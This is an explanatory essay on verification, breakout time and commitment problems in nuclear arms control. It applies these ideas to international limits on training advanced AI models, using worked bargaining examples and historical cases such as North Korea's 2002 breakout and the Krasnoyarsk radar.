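# Breakout time and the limits of verified restraint, from nuclear weapons to AI

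## What does verification establish, and what does it leave open?

Verification means gathering and judging evidence on whether a party is keeping an agreement. It helped make arms control possible between states that did not trust each other, and people who want international limits on advanced artificial intelligence hope to use it the same way. But the evidence covers only what a state has done and is doing, and the other parties also care about what it will do next. This gap matters most when the state keeps the means to resume the forbidden activity quickly, a move that nuclear specialists call breakout.

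Suppose an inspector visits a sealed plant on Monday, finds every machine idle and certifies that the state is in full compliance. On Tuesday the state cuts the seals and starts the machines. The certificate was accurate on Monday, but it gave no protection against what the state did the next day.

Something close to this happened in North Korea. Under the Agreed Framework, a 1994 deal with the United States, North Korea froze a reactor, a fuel plant, a plant for separating plutonium and two half-built power stations. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that states use nuclear material peacefully, were there continuously for eight years. According to the IAEA's *Implementation of Safeguards in the Democratic People's Republic of Korea* (2002), North Korea announced on 12 December 2002 that it was lifting the freeze. By 21 December it had cut most of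 the seals at the reactor, and on 27 December it told the inspectors to leave. Two months later the Congressional Research Service (2003), the research arm of the US Congress, listed the frozen installations as open again.

IAEA inspectors had verified only North Korea's nuclear freeze and had never certified its full compliance. Since 1993 the agency had been unable to confirm that the country had declared all its nuclear material.

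### Four things a rival wants to know

A rival wants to know what a state is doing at its declared sites, whether it is doing anything elsewhere, how much capacity it has kept, and what it intends to do later. Inspectors can answer some of these questions much better than others.

Verification works best for present activity at declared sites. Seals, cameras, samples and material accounts give inspectors a fairly full picture, and they worked in North Korea, where the IAEA's staff reported the broken seals almost at once. Someone still has to interpret the data. Woolf (2011), in *Monitoring and Verification in Arms Control*, describes the step from evidence to a finding of compliance as essentially political, because treaty language can be unclear and some uncertainty always survives the technical analysis. The Arms Control Association's *Witness for the Prosecution* makes the same distinction,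 using "monitoring" for the collection of data and "verification" for the judgment, though in ordinary use "verification" covers both.

Hidden activity is harder to verify. The IAEA looks for undeclared material and sites across a state, but the best result it can report is that it found no sign of any. The agency acknowledges in its safeguards glossary that absolute assurance is impossible. Iran failed to declare three of the four facilities where it had enriched uranium (Carnegie Endowment, 2015). In the Washington Institute's *Iran's Nuclear Breakout Time*, Olli Heinonen, a former head of safeguards at the IAEA, lists other surprises, including a Russian centrifuge programme that went undetected for years and a reactor in Syria. In October 2002 the United States announced that North Korean officials had acknowledged a secret uranium enrichment programme. Inspectors had been monitoring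 the country's frozen reactor for eight years, but that could not have revealed it.

Inspectors can verify only part of the capacity a state retains. They can count centrifuges, the spinning machines that enrich uranium, and weigh stocks of nuclear material, but they cannot put engineers' knowledge under seal. The larger difficulty is that retaining capacity is often legal. The IAEA knew that more than 8,000 spent fuel rods, containing a significant amount of plutonium, lay under seal in a pond beside the North Korean reactor, and their presence there was consistent with the freeze. An accurate count of such material and equipment shows how fast a state could move toward a weapon, but a state can pass inspection while retaining a great deal of capacity.

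Inspection cannot establish what a state will intend in the future. In acquisition path analysis, the IAEA maps the routes by which a state could acquire bomb material, but its rules exclude any judgment about whether the state means to take them. Intelligence agencies do make such judgments. In 2025 US agencies assessed that Iran was not building a nuclear weapon and that its supreme leader had not reauthorised the programme he suspended in 2003, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Iran and Nuclear Weapons Production* (2026). But a leader can decide to build a weapon the week after such an assessment. North Korea said it ended its freeze because American-backed fuel oil deliveries had been suspended, which happened after the dispute over enrichment. Inspectors could not have predicted these events from the seals they checked in 1998.

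Inspection can still offer indirect evidence about intent. Woolf reports that fifteen years of inspections under START, the 1991 treaty that cut American and Soviet long-range nuclear forces, gave the two governments practice in settling compliance questions together. A state that cooperates for years gives others some reason to expect that it will keep cooperating, but no guarantee.

### Latency, breakout and the time to respond

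A state's latency is its capacity to build a forbidden capability that it has not built. A threshold state has enough latency to build a nuclear weapon soon after deciding to. Latency alone does not establish a state's motive, because a large civilian nuclear industry produces a lot of it as a by-product. Some states deliberately keep or build latency to have the option of a weapon, which specialists call hedging.

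Breakout is a move, open or secret, from permitted activity to the forbidden capability. Breakout time runs from the decision to break out to a defined forbidden result. For uranium, the usual end point is enough weapons-grade material for one bomb, which the IAEA puts at 25 kilograms of the isotope uranium-235 in highly enriched form. This convention is debatable. The Arms Control Association's *Understanding Breakout Calculations* objects that the material must still be made into a weapon, and that a state would be very unlikely to risk everything on a single untested device. Negotiators still used the convention in the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran, which aimed for a breakout time of at least a year.

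The response window is the time other parties have to detect a breakout, decide what to do and act before it succeeds. They can stop a breakout only if detection time, plus decision time, plus the time for the response to take effect, comes to less than the breakout time. In symbols:

D + C + R < B

Here D is detection time, C is the time governments take to choose a response, R is the time the response needs to take effect, and B is breakout time.

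U.S. law has applied this idea since 1978. Under the U.S. Code's *Subsequent arrangements*, American officials approving certain transfers of nuclear material for reprocessing must give foremost weight to whether the United States would have "timely warning" of a diversion, well before the other state could turn the material into an explosive. Paul Nitze, who negotiated arms treaties for the Reagan administration, defined effective verification similarly. In the version that the New Paradigms Forum's *FMCT Verification* quotes, the United States had to detect a militarily significant violation early enough to deny the other side its benefit. Krass, writing for the Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI in 1985, concluded from almost forty years of experience that only this standard could keep a verification system workable.

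Whether a response arrives in time depends heavily on the breakout time. Suppose detection takes one month, governments need two months to agree on what happened and what to do, and sanctions or military measures need two more months to take effect, for a total delay of five months. If the breakout time is twelve months, the response takes effect seven months before the state could finish. If the breakout time is one month, the state finishes at about the time it is detected, and the response takes effect four months too late.

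If inspectors had perfect instruments, detection would take no time and the delay would fall from five months to four. The twelve-month case already left enough time to respond. In the one-month case, the response would still be three months late, and no further improvement in inspection could help, because inspection directly shortens only detection time. Unambiguous evidence may give governments less to argue about, but it does not make sanctions take effect sooner. To respond in time in the one-month case, governments would have to decide much faster, find a response that works much faster, or lengthen the breakout time by removing capacity before a breakout begins.

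The IAEA's planning figures show how little time verification can leave for a response. Its glossary gives seven to ten days for turning highly enriched uranium metal into bomb components, one to three months for plutonium in spent fuel, and three to twelve months for low-enriched uranium. These figures assume that every plant is ready and the non-nuclear parts of the bomb already exist, so most states would need longer. The Nonproliferation Policy Education Center's *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* explains that, under the agency's criteria, detection time should roughly match this conversion time. But an inspectorate that only just met the target would discover the diversion at about the time the components were ready, and governments would have to decide and respond in the time it took to transport and assemble them.

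Satisfying the inequality means that a response could arrive in time, but leaves open whether anyone would respond. Ikle (1960), in *The Violation of Arms-Control Agreements*, argued that the risk of detection deters a violator only if he expects the consequences to outweigh the gains. Roberts (2001), in *Revisiting Fred Iklé's 1961 Question, “After Detection—What?”*, recounts that Iklé doubted that merely restoring the earlier military balance would be enough, since a violator who risks nothing worse than a return to the starting point may as well try.

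### Open and covert breakout

In an open breakout, the state makes little effort to hide what it is doing, so detection time drops almost to zero and the outcome depends on the response. When North Korea removed the seals in December 2002, the world knew within days. The IAEA's *Fact Sheet on DPRK Nuclear Safeguards* records that the agency's board referred the matter to the UN Security Council on 12 February 2003, and that the Council expressed its "concern" on 9 April. That was about three and a half months after the first seals came off, longer than the IAEA's general estimate of one to three months for plutonium in spent fuel. North Korea was slower than that estimate, and its first nuclear test came in October 2006. Better cameras would not have helped, because other governments knew of the breach almost immediately and had nearly four years to respond before the test.

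Covert breakout, often called sneakout in the nuclear literature, takes place at undeclared sites or by hidden means. Detecting it can use up all the time available to respond. In his estimates for the Washington Institute, Heinonen expected inspectors to catch a violation within two weeks at worst if Iran did not try to conceal it, with another week or two before the IAEA's board took formal action. If Iran did try to conceal it, environmental samples would take at least two months to analyse, and a second round of samples and explanations would take at least another month. He considered entirely separate secret facilities the hardest case and gave no figure for them.

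A state can also combine the two methods, for instance by producing low-enriched uranium in a known plant and enriching it to weapons grade in a small secret one. Or it can exceed a limit so gradually that no single step looks like a breach. This mainly lengthens decision time, because governments can argue for months about whether a breach has occurred.

Woolf notes that hidden facilities add expense and may leave a state less sure that its weapons will work. But even a slow covert route can succeed, because a state that needs two years and goes unnoticed for two years leaves its rivals no time to respond. A published breakout time can therefore be misleading. The Congressional Research Service points out that the one-year figure for Iran covered only declared facilities, although the US government had judged that Iran was more likely to use covert ones.

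### What a pause on AI would restrict

The most capable AI models are very large collections of numbers called weights. Developers arrive at these numbers by training, in which a computer gives the model examples and tasks, scores its output, adjusts the numbers slightly to improve the score, and repeats this an enormous number of times. Training uses many thousands of specialised chips, often for months. Compute is the field's term for the chips and running time used to train or operate a model.

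Once training ends, the weights, which store what the model has learned, are saved in a file. Anyone who has the file and enough chips can run the model to answer questions or do tasks, without repeating the training. Running one copy takes far less compute than training did. The file can also be copied like any other, and some developers publish theirs as open-weight models, which anyone can download.

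A pause is an agreed halt to the development of more capable AI models. Its most obvious target is the large training run. Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, calls such a run a reasonably visible industrial event, because it needs chips, electricity and coordination, and can leave evidence before the model is finished. But the same data center may also serve permitted research, commercial products or military work, so a satellite picture reveals little about what its chips are being used for. Depending on its terms, a pause might also cover research on training methods or some uses of existing models. Unless the parties agreed otherwise, they would keep their chips, their staff and the weights of earlier models, so in nuclear terms they would retain a great deal of latency.

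The same inequality applies to AI, but its terms are harder to measure. Nobody has settled what the forbidden result should be. It could be the end of a training run above the limit or the first use of the resulting model. Breakout time also may not stay fixed during a pause, since better training methods can get more capability from the same compute. And a finished model spreads more easily than uranium. Daley warns that a system provides "information, not a warning" if it catches a forbidden run only after someone has trained and copied the model.

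He also uses the nuclear comparison for method rather than strategy, because some arms-control agreements rested on parity between the two sides, while a large enough lead in AI might last. It is therefore unclear whether states that can resume AI development quickly could ever have enough time to respond to a breakout, and how much that time depends on what an agreement lets them keep.

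## Why can a state not bind its own future choices?

A government can sign an agreement in good faith and still fail to reassure its rivals, because it may have good reasons to act differently once its position has improved. Within a country, a court can hold people to a contract they have come to regret, but no court can reliably do this to a powerful government. Political scientists call it a commitment problem when a bargain fails because a party cannot credibly promise to keep it once its power has grown.

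The standard account comes from Fearon's *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995). War is costly, so there should always be some peaceful division of the disputed goods that both sides prefer to fighting. Fearon asks why states sometimes fail to settle on one. Part of his answer is that governments hide their strength and bluff about their resolve, and better information helps with that. But he also showed that states that know each other's strength and motives perfectly could still go to war if one of them was about to become much stronger. The rising state would use its new power to demand more, whatever it had promised before. Its rival would see this coming and might prefer to fight while the odds were good, even if it expected no attack, because it feared the terms it would later have to accept in peace.

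### A worked example

Suppose states A and B divide a prize worth 100 in each of two periods. They can agree on a split, or they can fight, in which case the winner takes everything from then on and each side loses 10 by fighting. B has the means to break out but has not used them. If the two fought today, B would have a 10% chance of winning. If B breaks out, it will be ready by the start of the second period and would then have an 80% chance of winning. Both sides know all of this.

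If A fights now, it has a 90% chance of winning a prize worth 200 over the two periods. That chance is worth 180, or 170 after the cost of fighting. B's 10% chance is worth 20, or 10 after the cost of fighting. A peaceful split of 90 to 10 in both periods would give A 180 and B 20, so each would be 10 better off than if they fought.

B would not keep to this split. After a breakout it could fight for an 80% chance of the second prize, which is worth 80, or 70 after subtracting the losses from fighting, so it will accept no less than 70. That leaves A with 30 from the second prize. Even if B also gave A the whole of the first prize, A would end up with 130, which is 40 less than it gets by fighting now. B cannot make up the difference, because it has nothing more to give in the first period and both sides know that it would break any more generous promise about the second.

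If breakout would raise B's chance only to 30%, fighting in the second period would be worth 20 to B. A could then keep 80, and waiting could bring A as much as 180, so peace is possible again. It stops being possible once breakout would raise B's chance above 40%.

| B's chance of winning after breakout | Least B will accept in period two | Most A can get by waiting | What A gets by fighting now |
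|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 20 | 180 | 170 |
| 40% | 30 | 170 | 170 |
| 80% | 70 | 130 | 170 |

Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, gives the general rule. Bargaining breaks down when the shift in power from one period to the next is larger than the surplus that the two sides save by not fighting. If we ignore the discount that states put on later gains, the condition is:

F_B(2) − F_B(1) > V − [F_A(1) + F_B(1)]

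Here F is what a state can secure by fighting in a given period, and V is the total value at stake at the start. In the example the surplus is 200 − (170 + 10) = 20. A breakout to 80% raises what B can secure from 10 to 70. This shift of 60 exceeds the surplus, so there is war. A breakout to 30% raises it from 10 to 20, a shift of 10, which is less than the surplus. Powell finds the same condition behind wars over a rival's growth, wars caused by a large advantage to striking first, and wars over territory that would make its new owner stronger.

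In these models power often shifts by itself, for instance because one economy grows faster. Breakout is a choice, so its speed matters. A "period" in the example is the time between A's chances to act. A observes everything whether the breakout is fast or slow, but a slower one would give it time to attack while B's chance of winning was still 10%. The attempt would then be worth nothing to B, since a 10% chance of 100 only just covers the cost of fighting. A's threat to attack would be credible, because fighting at that point is worth 80 to A, while letting the breakout finish leaves it with 30 at most. A small share of the second prize would therefore be enough to keep B from trying, and A would not need to fight first.

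*Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) treats invasion, limited strikes, sanctions and an arms build-up as equivalent forms of "fighting", because a state that uses any of them accepts losses to protect its position. For a state considering an arms agreement, fighting now may simply mean refusing to sign and continuing to arm.

The history moderately supports the argument. German leaders in 1914 feared the growth of Russian military power, and Fearon points out that Russia could not have promised to stay restrained in the Balkans once it was stronger. This fear made Berlin more willing to risk war, but Fearon does not think it caused the First World War by itself. Other causes, such as miscalculation, also contributed.

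### The right to leave

The main nuclear treaties let their members withdraw, so joining one does not permanently bind a state. Joyner (2012) counts the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), under which most of the world's states have renounced the bomb, among the treaties that expressly allow a party to end its obligations unilaterally. Under Article X, a state may withdraw with three months' notice if it decides that "extraordinary events" related to the treaty's subject have jeopardised its "supreme interests".

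Nielsen and Simpson (2004) trace this wording to the 1963 treaty that banned nuclear tests everywhere except underground. Hansard (1963), the record of the British Parliament, prints the earlier clause in full. The NPT's drafters added the requirements that a departing state also notify the UN Security Council and describe the events that led it to withdraw. Bunn and Rhinelander (2005) argue in *The Right to Withdraw from the NPT* that such requirements make the right conditional. They may be right about the law, but the departing state itself decides whether its supreme interests are in danger. The conditions give other governments grounds to object but no means of keeping that state in the treaty.

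North Korea announced its withdrawal from the NPT in 1993 and suspended the announcement one day before it would have taken effect. In January 2003 it revived the 1993 notice and claimed that it had to wait only one more day. Ford writes, in an article on deterring withdrawal from the treaty, that the Security Council did not act on the exit until North Korea's first nuclear test.

North Korea had broken its obligations well before it left, so the United States offers a clearer example of lawful exit. The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972 limited American and Soviet defences against long-range missiles and required six months' notice of withdrawal. The United States gave notice in December 2001 and left in June 2002. A state can comply with such a treaty until the day it leaves. More recent departures have taken different forms. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *The Future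 of Nuclear Arms Control* lists three abandoned treaties, on missiles, conventional forces and observation flights. It also lists New START, whose transparency measures Russia suspended in 2023 without formally leaving the treaty.

Notice periods have some value, and people drafting AI agreements have proposed their own. If a state honours the period, its rivals learn of the danger at once and gain time before the forbidden work begins. In the previous section's example of a one-month breakout, governments needed four months to decide and respond once they knew. Three months' notice plus the one-month breakout would give them exactly four months, and six months' notice would give them seven. But the state most likely to rush for a weapon is also the least likely to wait out its notice period.

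### After detection, what?

In the worked example, A also has a commitment problem. Once B has broken out, A has only a 20% chance of winning, so fighting is worth 10 to it, while conceding lets it keep as much as 30. A may have sworn to fight if B broke out, but it would do better to concede when the time comes, and B can work this out in advance. Fearon notes that if the declining state could bind itself to fight later, it would have no need to fight now.

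Fred Iklé, who later ran the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, had made a similar point in practical terms in 1960 and 1961, when a nuclear test ban was under discussion. He argued that detection alone does not deter, and he sorted the possible consequences of getting caught into four kinds: the reaction of world opinion, the injured country's political reaction, military measures that restore the situation that would have existed without the agreement, and measures that go beyond restoring it.

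By Roberts's account, Iklé had little faith in world opinion because people forget quickly. He expected economic and political sanctions to work better on cautious violators than on adventurous ones, and he doubted that governments would keep them up, since the injured country usually has other policies it does not want to put at risk. Restoration alone gives a violator little to fear. That left punishment, which Iklé acknowledged would require the injured state to spend more on defence, accept sharper military competition, and show beforehand that it was ready to do both.

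Such readiness is expensive even if nobody cheats. Powell quotes a 1953 letter in which President Eisenhower worried that the cost of staying ready to retaliate against the Soviet Union at any moment might, if it continued indefinitely, drive the country to war or to some form of dictatorship. He did not choose war, but it is hard to keep a threat credible for decades.

Writing in 2001, forty years after Iklé, Roberts thought governments had far better tools. The United States had since joined more than thirty arms-control measures, many with their own bodies for handling disputes, and the Security Council had taken on the role of final enforcer. The American negotiator Robert Gallucci credited sanctions with helping to bring North Korea to the 1994 deal. But the spread of treaties with many members had also weakened the motive to enforce them. Middle Eastern states took little interest in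 North Korea's violations, and East Asian states took little interest in Iraq's. Roberts found few cases in which anyone had restored compliance without a change of regime, and he concluded that the problem had "changed hardly at all".

Koch, Scheber and Guthe (2018) are more pessimistic in *Securing Compliance With Arms Control Agreements*. They studied German rearmament after the First World War, Iraq's defiance of UN disarmament resolutions, North Korea's nuclear programme, and a Soviet radar near Krasnoyarsk that broke the ABM Treaty. Only the radar dispute ended both peacefully and successfully. The United States discovered the radar in 1983 and insisted on its complete removal until Mikhail Gorbachev agreed in 1989. In the other three cases, the violator generally cared more about cheating than the enforcers cared about stopping it. The study shows that enforcers often lose interest,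 but Koch and colleagues acknowledge that they chose cases in which someone had cheated, so it cannot show how often the prospect of a response kept a state honest. The radar was also a slow and visible project, which left six years for argument. A state facing a fast breakout would not have that time.

### Why a state may refuse to be watched

So far the example has assumed that A can see everything. B may have good reasons not to allow this, even if it doesn't plan to cheat. Coe and Vaynman model B's decision whether to allow inspections. Inspections make A more likely to catch B arming, but they may also teach A things that would help it in a war. A workable deal must therefore reveal enough to deter B from cheating, but not so much that A is tempted to exploit what it has learned. Sometimes no level of openness meets both conditions. The obstacle is again a promise about the future, since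 A cannot commit to ignoring useful military secrets.

Iraq is Coe and Vaynman's most striking case. It had suspended its banned weapons programmes by 1996, though it planned to resume them after sanctions ended. It still obstructed inspectors, above all at Saddam Hussein's palaces and at the Special Security Office. That office was responsible both for hiding the weapons programmes and for protecting Saddam, at a time when the United States was trying to help his opponents overthrow him. American officials read the obstruction as a sign of hidden weapons. Coe and Vaynman say the 2003 war would not have happened without this conflict between transparency and security. That is hard to prove, but the captured recordings they cite show Saddam's circle discussing what inspections would mean for the regime's safety.

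The same conflict helps explain which weapons states have managed to limit. Between the world wars the great powers capped large warships, which spies could count in the dockyards. They failed to cap armies and air forces, partly because Britain feared that inspectors would discover how poorly prepared it was. In the 1980s the United States proposed inspections anywhere and at any time to check a ban on intermediate-range missiles, then realised that it could not accept Soviet inspectors on the same terms. The two sides settled for narrower inspections, aided by a sensor that could identify a banned missile as it left a factory without revealing the design of permitted ones.

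Coe and Vaynman also draw a conclusion that seems to contradict the worked example. They argue that if inspection revealed nothing except compliance, a deal would be possible however quickly B could arm and however slowly A could respond. Cheating would leave both sides where they would have been without a deal, and both would save the cost of an arms race in the meantime. This argument holds if A would otherwise have put up with B's arming, but not if A could fight now for 170 and the deal is likely to leave it with 130. Coe and Vaynman largely set that second case aside by assuming that periods are short and that B has only a modest chance of success in each, so A can react before much has changed. Whether their conclusion applies to a given technology depends on whether this assumption is true of it.

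### When promises hold

States do keep many promises that they could profitably break. An analysis in War on the Rocks, an online publication on security policy, looked beyond the American-Russian record and found that arms control is possible in tense periods as well as calm ones. The worked example leaves out most of what makes this possible, because B deals only with A, twice, over one prize.

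Suppose instead that B would also lose trade, allies, its reputation in other negotiations, or its leaders' standing at home if it broke out. If the loss came to 40 or more, breakout and war would be worth no more than 30 to B in the second period. A could then keep 70, and waiting could bring it at least 170, which matches what it gets by fighting. B's promise can therefore be breakable, as long as B would lose enough by breaking it that A does at least as well by waiting as by fighting. The faster and larger the shift in power, the greater that loss has to be.

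Reputation can deter a state from breaking its word when it expects similar dealings in the future and others will remember how it behaved. Fearon also describes public commitments that would hurt leaders politically at home if they broke them. Domestic law can work in the same way. If a statute bans an activity, a government that wants to pursue it must either repeal the statute, which takes time and warns outsiders, or break it and risk exposure by its own courts, press and officials. This helps much less where a leader can ignore the law or work in secret. Even in a constitutional state the effect is temporary, and Powell lists the inability of one Congress to bind another among his examples of the commitment problem. Koch and colleagues conclude that authoritarian governments are more prone to cheat, although Germany was a democracy for most of the years in which it evaded the limits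 imposed on it after the First World War.

All of these consequences follow the breach, so they deter only a state that will still be exposed to them. Fearon compares the situation to two gunslingers, each of whom would like to shoot the other in the back. Expecting to meet many times does not restrain them, because the loser of the first encounter will not be alive to retaliate. The comparison does not fit most arms-control violations, because the injured state survives and can respond for years, but it would fit a breakout that brought a lasting and decisive advantage. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, applies Fearon's argument to AI systems far more capable than people, and its author sees a significant risk of pre-emptive war before any state builds such a system.

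Another way out, which does not rely on punishment, is for the rising state to limit its own new strength. Fearon observes that it may gain by doing so. In the worked example, B gets only 10 if A fights now. If B could first give up enough capacity that a breakout would raise its chance of winning no higher than 30%, A could safely wait, and B would get at least 20. This works only if B could not quickly rebuild what it had given up.

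## How have arms-control plans dealt with the danger of rapid rearmament?

Planners have known since 1946 that a state could give up a weapon, keep the factories and later rearm. American officials first proposed taking the factories out of national control. The negotiators of the ABM Treaty restricted only the part of a missile defence that takes longest to build. Some advocates of nuclear disarmament have argued instead that every state's ability to rebuild could keep the peace.

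### International ownership

In January 1946 the US government asked a committee under Dean Acheson, then under secretary of state, how the world might control atomic energy. The committee turned to five consultants, led by David Lilienthal, the head of a federal power agency. One of them was J. Robert Oppenheimer, who had directed the laboratory that designed the first atomic bombs. Historians usually call the consultants' work the Acheson–Lilienthal report.

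In *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy*, Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues (1946) unanimously rejected the plan popular at the time, which was to ban atomic weapons, let each country develop nuclear power, and send inspectors to check compliance. Making nuclear power and making bombs require many of the same steps, using the same mines, enrichment plants and reactors, so inspectors at a lawful plant would have to work out what its owner meant to do with the product. Only the owner's promise would keep that product from being used in a bomb, and rivals who doubted the promise would have a strong reason to start secret programmes of their own.

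The consultants also doubted that inspectors could do the job. A single plant for enriching uranium by gas diffusion would need about 300 inspectors, who would have to check people as well as instruments. Able scientists would not want a career of policing and auditing. Inspectors who did no research would also fall behind, and they could not search intelligently for types of factory they had never heard of.

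Barnard and colleagues proposed an Atomic Development Authority under the United Nations that would control the world's uranium and thorium, the raw materials of atomic energy. The Authority would run the mines, the enrichment plants and the reactors that made plutonium, and would do all research on atomic explosives. Countries could run small research reactors and, eventually, some power stations. The Authority would lease them "denatured" fuel, which contained a substance that made it unsuitable for bombs until someone built a fairly complex plant to remove it.

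This arrangement would have made violations much easier to recognise. If only the Authority may mine uranium, an inspector who finds any other mine has found a violation, whatever the mine is for. In an early estimate of breakout time, the consultants said that a state that diverted the fuel from one of the permitted power reactors might need two or three years to make a small number of weapons. That figure depended on denaturing, which people soon questioned. According to the State Department's *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* (1946), a press release from that April, the general who had run the wartime bomb project called its leading scientists together to reconsider how much safety denaturing provided.

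The dangerous plants still had to stand on some country's territory, and the Authority could not defend them against the host's army. The consultants therefore wanted to spread plants and stockpiles among countries. If one government seized the plants on its soil, everyone would know, and the others would have similar plants on theirs. The consultants also wanted to keep the stockpiles small, so that a seizure would yield little at first. In the previous section's example, B's chance of winning rose to 80% because only B broke out. B would gain much less if A could quickly do the same.

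The plan was never tried. The United States took a revised version, the Baruch Plan, to the United Nations, and the Soviet Union rejected it. The original plan might have needed little trust once it was fully in place, but the Soviet Union would first have had to trust the United States for years. The United States could have kept making bombs for some time while the Authority took control of uranium elsewhere, and the consultants left the timetable to negotiation. They acknowledged that, until similar plants were built in other countries, those countries could rely only on America's peaceful intentions or on secret programmes of their own.

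### Restricting the slowest component

Breakout time depends on the slowest step a state still has to complete. Suppose, using invented figures, that a nationwide missile defence needs interceptors, which take two years to produce, and large radars, which take six. A state that starts on both at once will finish in six years, but one that already has the radars will finish in two. A treaty that capped interceptors but not radars would let a state build the radars in advance, which could shorten the warning time by four years.

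The ABM Treaty's negotiators applied this reasoning in 1972. They feared that a country with a nationwide missile defence might strike first, expecting to stop whatever missiles its victim had left. The treaty permitted only small local defences and restricted the large radars that a bigger system would need.

Both countries wanted some large radars to warn them of an attack, but a warning radar can look much like one that guides interceptors. The treaty therefore required new early-warning radars to be on the edge of a country's territory and face outward, where they would be poorly placed to direct a defence of the interior. Satellites could check a radar's position and direction, so nobody had to establish its purpose. An inspector under the 1946 plan could likewise have reported an illegal uranium mine without establishing what the uranium was for. A government that left the treaty after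 six months' notice would still have needed years to build the radars for a defence of the interior.

The Soviet radar near Krasnoyarsk, in Siberia, broke this rule. *Siberian Radar Facility Called Most Serious ABM Violation*, a press report in the CIA's files, places it more than 450 miles from the nearest border. It faced north-east, across Soviet territory. American reconnaissance satellites found it in 1983, while it was still under construction, and the United States accused the Soviet Union of a violation later that year. *A History of the ABM Treaty in Russia* (2000) points out that the United States had by then announced the Strategic Defense Initiative, a large missile-defence programme of its own.

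The Soviet military built the Krasnoyarsk radar for early warning of missiles from the north-east, according to Michael Krepon's *Krasnoyarsk* (Arms Control Wonk, 2019), which draws on an account by two former Soviet arms-control experts. The treaty allowed a site such as Noril'sk, but the weather there was harsh and there was no infrastructure, so the defence minister and the General Staff chose a cheaper place inland. Some American experts thought the radar could help protect missile fields in the south-west of the Soviet Union. Moscow claimed that it was for tracking objects in space. Prominent American supporters of arms control did not believe this, and a Soviet official conceded in an internal note in December 1986 that the radar contradicted the treaty.

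In July 1988, Moscow offered to dismantle the station if the United States would observe the treaty for another nine or ten years, the Los Angeles Times' *Kremlin Offers to Dismantle Radar Facility* reported. It stopped construction that October and proposed turning the site into a space research centre. The State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation* records Soviet negotiators arguing that they needed to destroy only the face of the transmitting antenna and could keep the building. Washington refused, and made dismantling a condition for a treaty on long-range nuclear weapons. Gorbachev dropped his own conditions in September 1989, and a month later his foreign minister publicly admitted that the station violated the treaty. The Los Angeles Times' *Big Radar Station Being Dismantled* did not report the first evidence of demolition until May 1990.

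The radar rule worked well as a source of warning. The United States found the station before it could operate, and the five years of argument before construction stopped did little military harm. But Krasnoyarsk is a weak test of how the superpowers would have handled a determined breakout, because Moscow had broken the rule to save money and Gorbachev wanted an arms treaty more than he wanted the radar.

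The episode also shows that rivals still guess at motives when a rule covers only visible facts. American hardliners took the radar as evidence that Moscow was preparing to fight a nuclear war. According to the Christian Science Monitor's *And in Moscow*, the radar strengthened the Reagan administration's case for building missile defences. American officials worried about the lawful radars too, because the whole Soviet network had some potential to support a nationwide defence and Moscow would not have to build those radars after a breakout.

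### Disarmed states that can rebuild

It is harder to find a slow component to restrict in a state that has already built nuclear weapons and given them up. Producing the explosive material is the slowest step, but such a state might have hidden some. Thomas Schelling, an economist who helped create the theory of nuclear deterrence, observed that enough plutonium for a bomb would fit in his refrigerator's freezer.

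Schelling (2009), in *A world without nuclear weapons?*, argued that "having the bomb" is a matter of degree that depends on how many weapons a government could assemble, and how soon. The United States needed about five years to build its first two. India, which had already built some, might need a few weeks or less to do it again.

Schelling was most worried about war. If a major war looked likely, each government would have to assume that the others were about to rebuild their weapons, so it would start rebuilding too. The first to finish could bomb its rival's weapons plants, or threaten to do so unless the rival let in teams to dismantle them. Governments would foresee this, so even in peacetime they would keep plans for rapid rebuilding and lists of plants to attack. Schelling concluded that a disarmed world would be "a nervous world".

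Schelling (2005), in *Reciprocal Measures for Arms Stabilization*, an essay first published in 1960, argued that an advantage to striking first makes war more likely even if both sides have it. A world with fewer weapons could therefore be more dangerous, and he questioned whether "no arms at all" was the right goal. The strategist Herman Kahn similarly warned that year that a state with a clear lead in rearming might feel it was doing the world a service by defeating its rival before the old balance of terror returned.

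The writer Jonathan Schell used the same facts to argue for abolition. In *Nuclear Weapons Reconstitution and its Discontents*, a review of the whole debate, Ford (2010) quotes the central claim of Schell's 1984 book *The Abolition*: "factory would deter factory, blueprint would deter blueprint". Nobody can erase the knowledge of how to make the bomb, so a state that broke an abolition agreement would soon face rivals with new bombs of their own, and its great effort would only have restored a stalemate. Schell called this "weaponless deterrence" and wanted the agreement to specify how ready to rebuild each state could be. Ford finds the same idea in the 1946 plan to spread nuclear plants among countries.

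In *Virtual nuclear arsenals*, the defence analyst Mazarr (1995) developed a version closer to existing forces. In his 1997 account, which Ford quotes, states would partly dismantle their weapons and keep the parts, so that they could reassemble a few dozen within days or weeks. Rebuilding would probably take longer under Schell's scheme, which would leave no weapons, only preparations for making them.

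### How much is a head start worth?

Rebuilding is a kind of response, so the first section's inequality, D + C + R < B, applies to it. Here, R is the time a rival needs to build its own weapons, and the state that broke out keeps a lead of:

Lead = (D + C + R) − B

If both sides can build equally fast, R equals B and the lead is D + C, the time the rival takes to notice and decide. If detection takes one month and the decision takes two, the lead is three months whether rebuilding takes two weeks or two years.

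| Situation | First state finishes | Rival starts | Rival finishes | Lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both need two weeks | Month 0.5 | Month 3 | Month 3.5 | 3 months |
| Both need two years | Month 24 | Month 3 | Month 27 | 3 months |
| War looms and both start at once; one needs a month, the other two | Month 1 | Month 0 | Month 2 | 1 month |

Slow rebuilding is still safer. In the two-year case, other governments have 23 months after detection to impose a blockade or bomb the plants with ordinary weapons. In the two-week case, the first state has its bombs before anyone has noticed. When war looms, the lead depends entirely on who builds faster, which gives every state a reason to shorten its own rebuilding time. The political scientist Kenneth Waltz expected states with virtual arsenals to worry about this constantly. David Kay, who has written on how inspectors might verify such arsenals,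 feared that governments would delay admitting a violation because the consequences would be so serious. This delay would lengthen both C and the lead.

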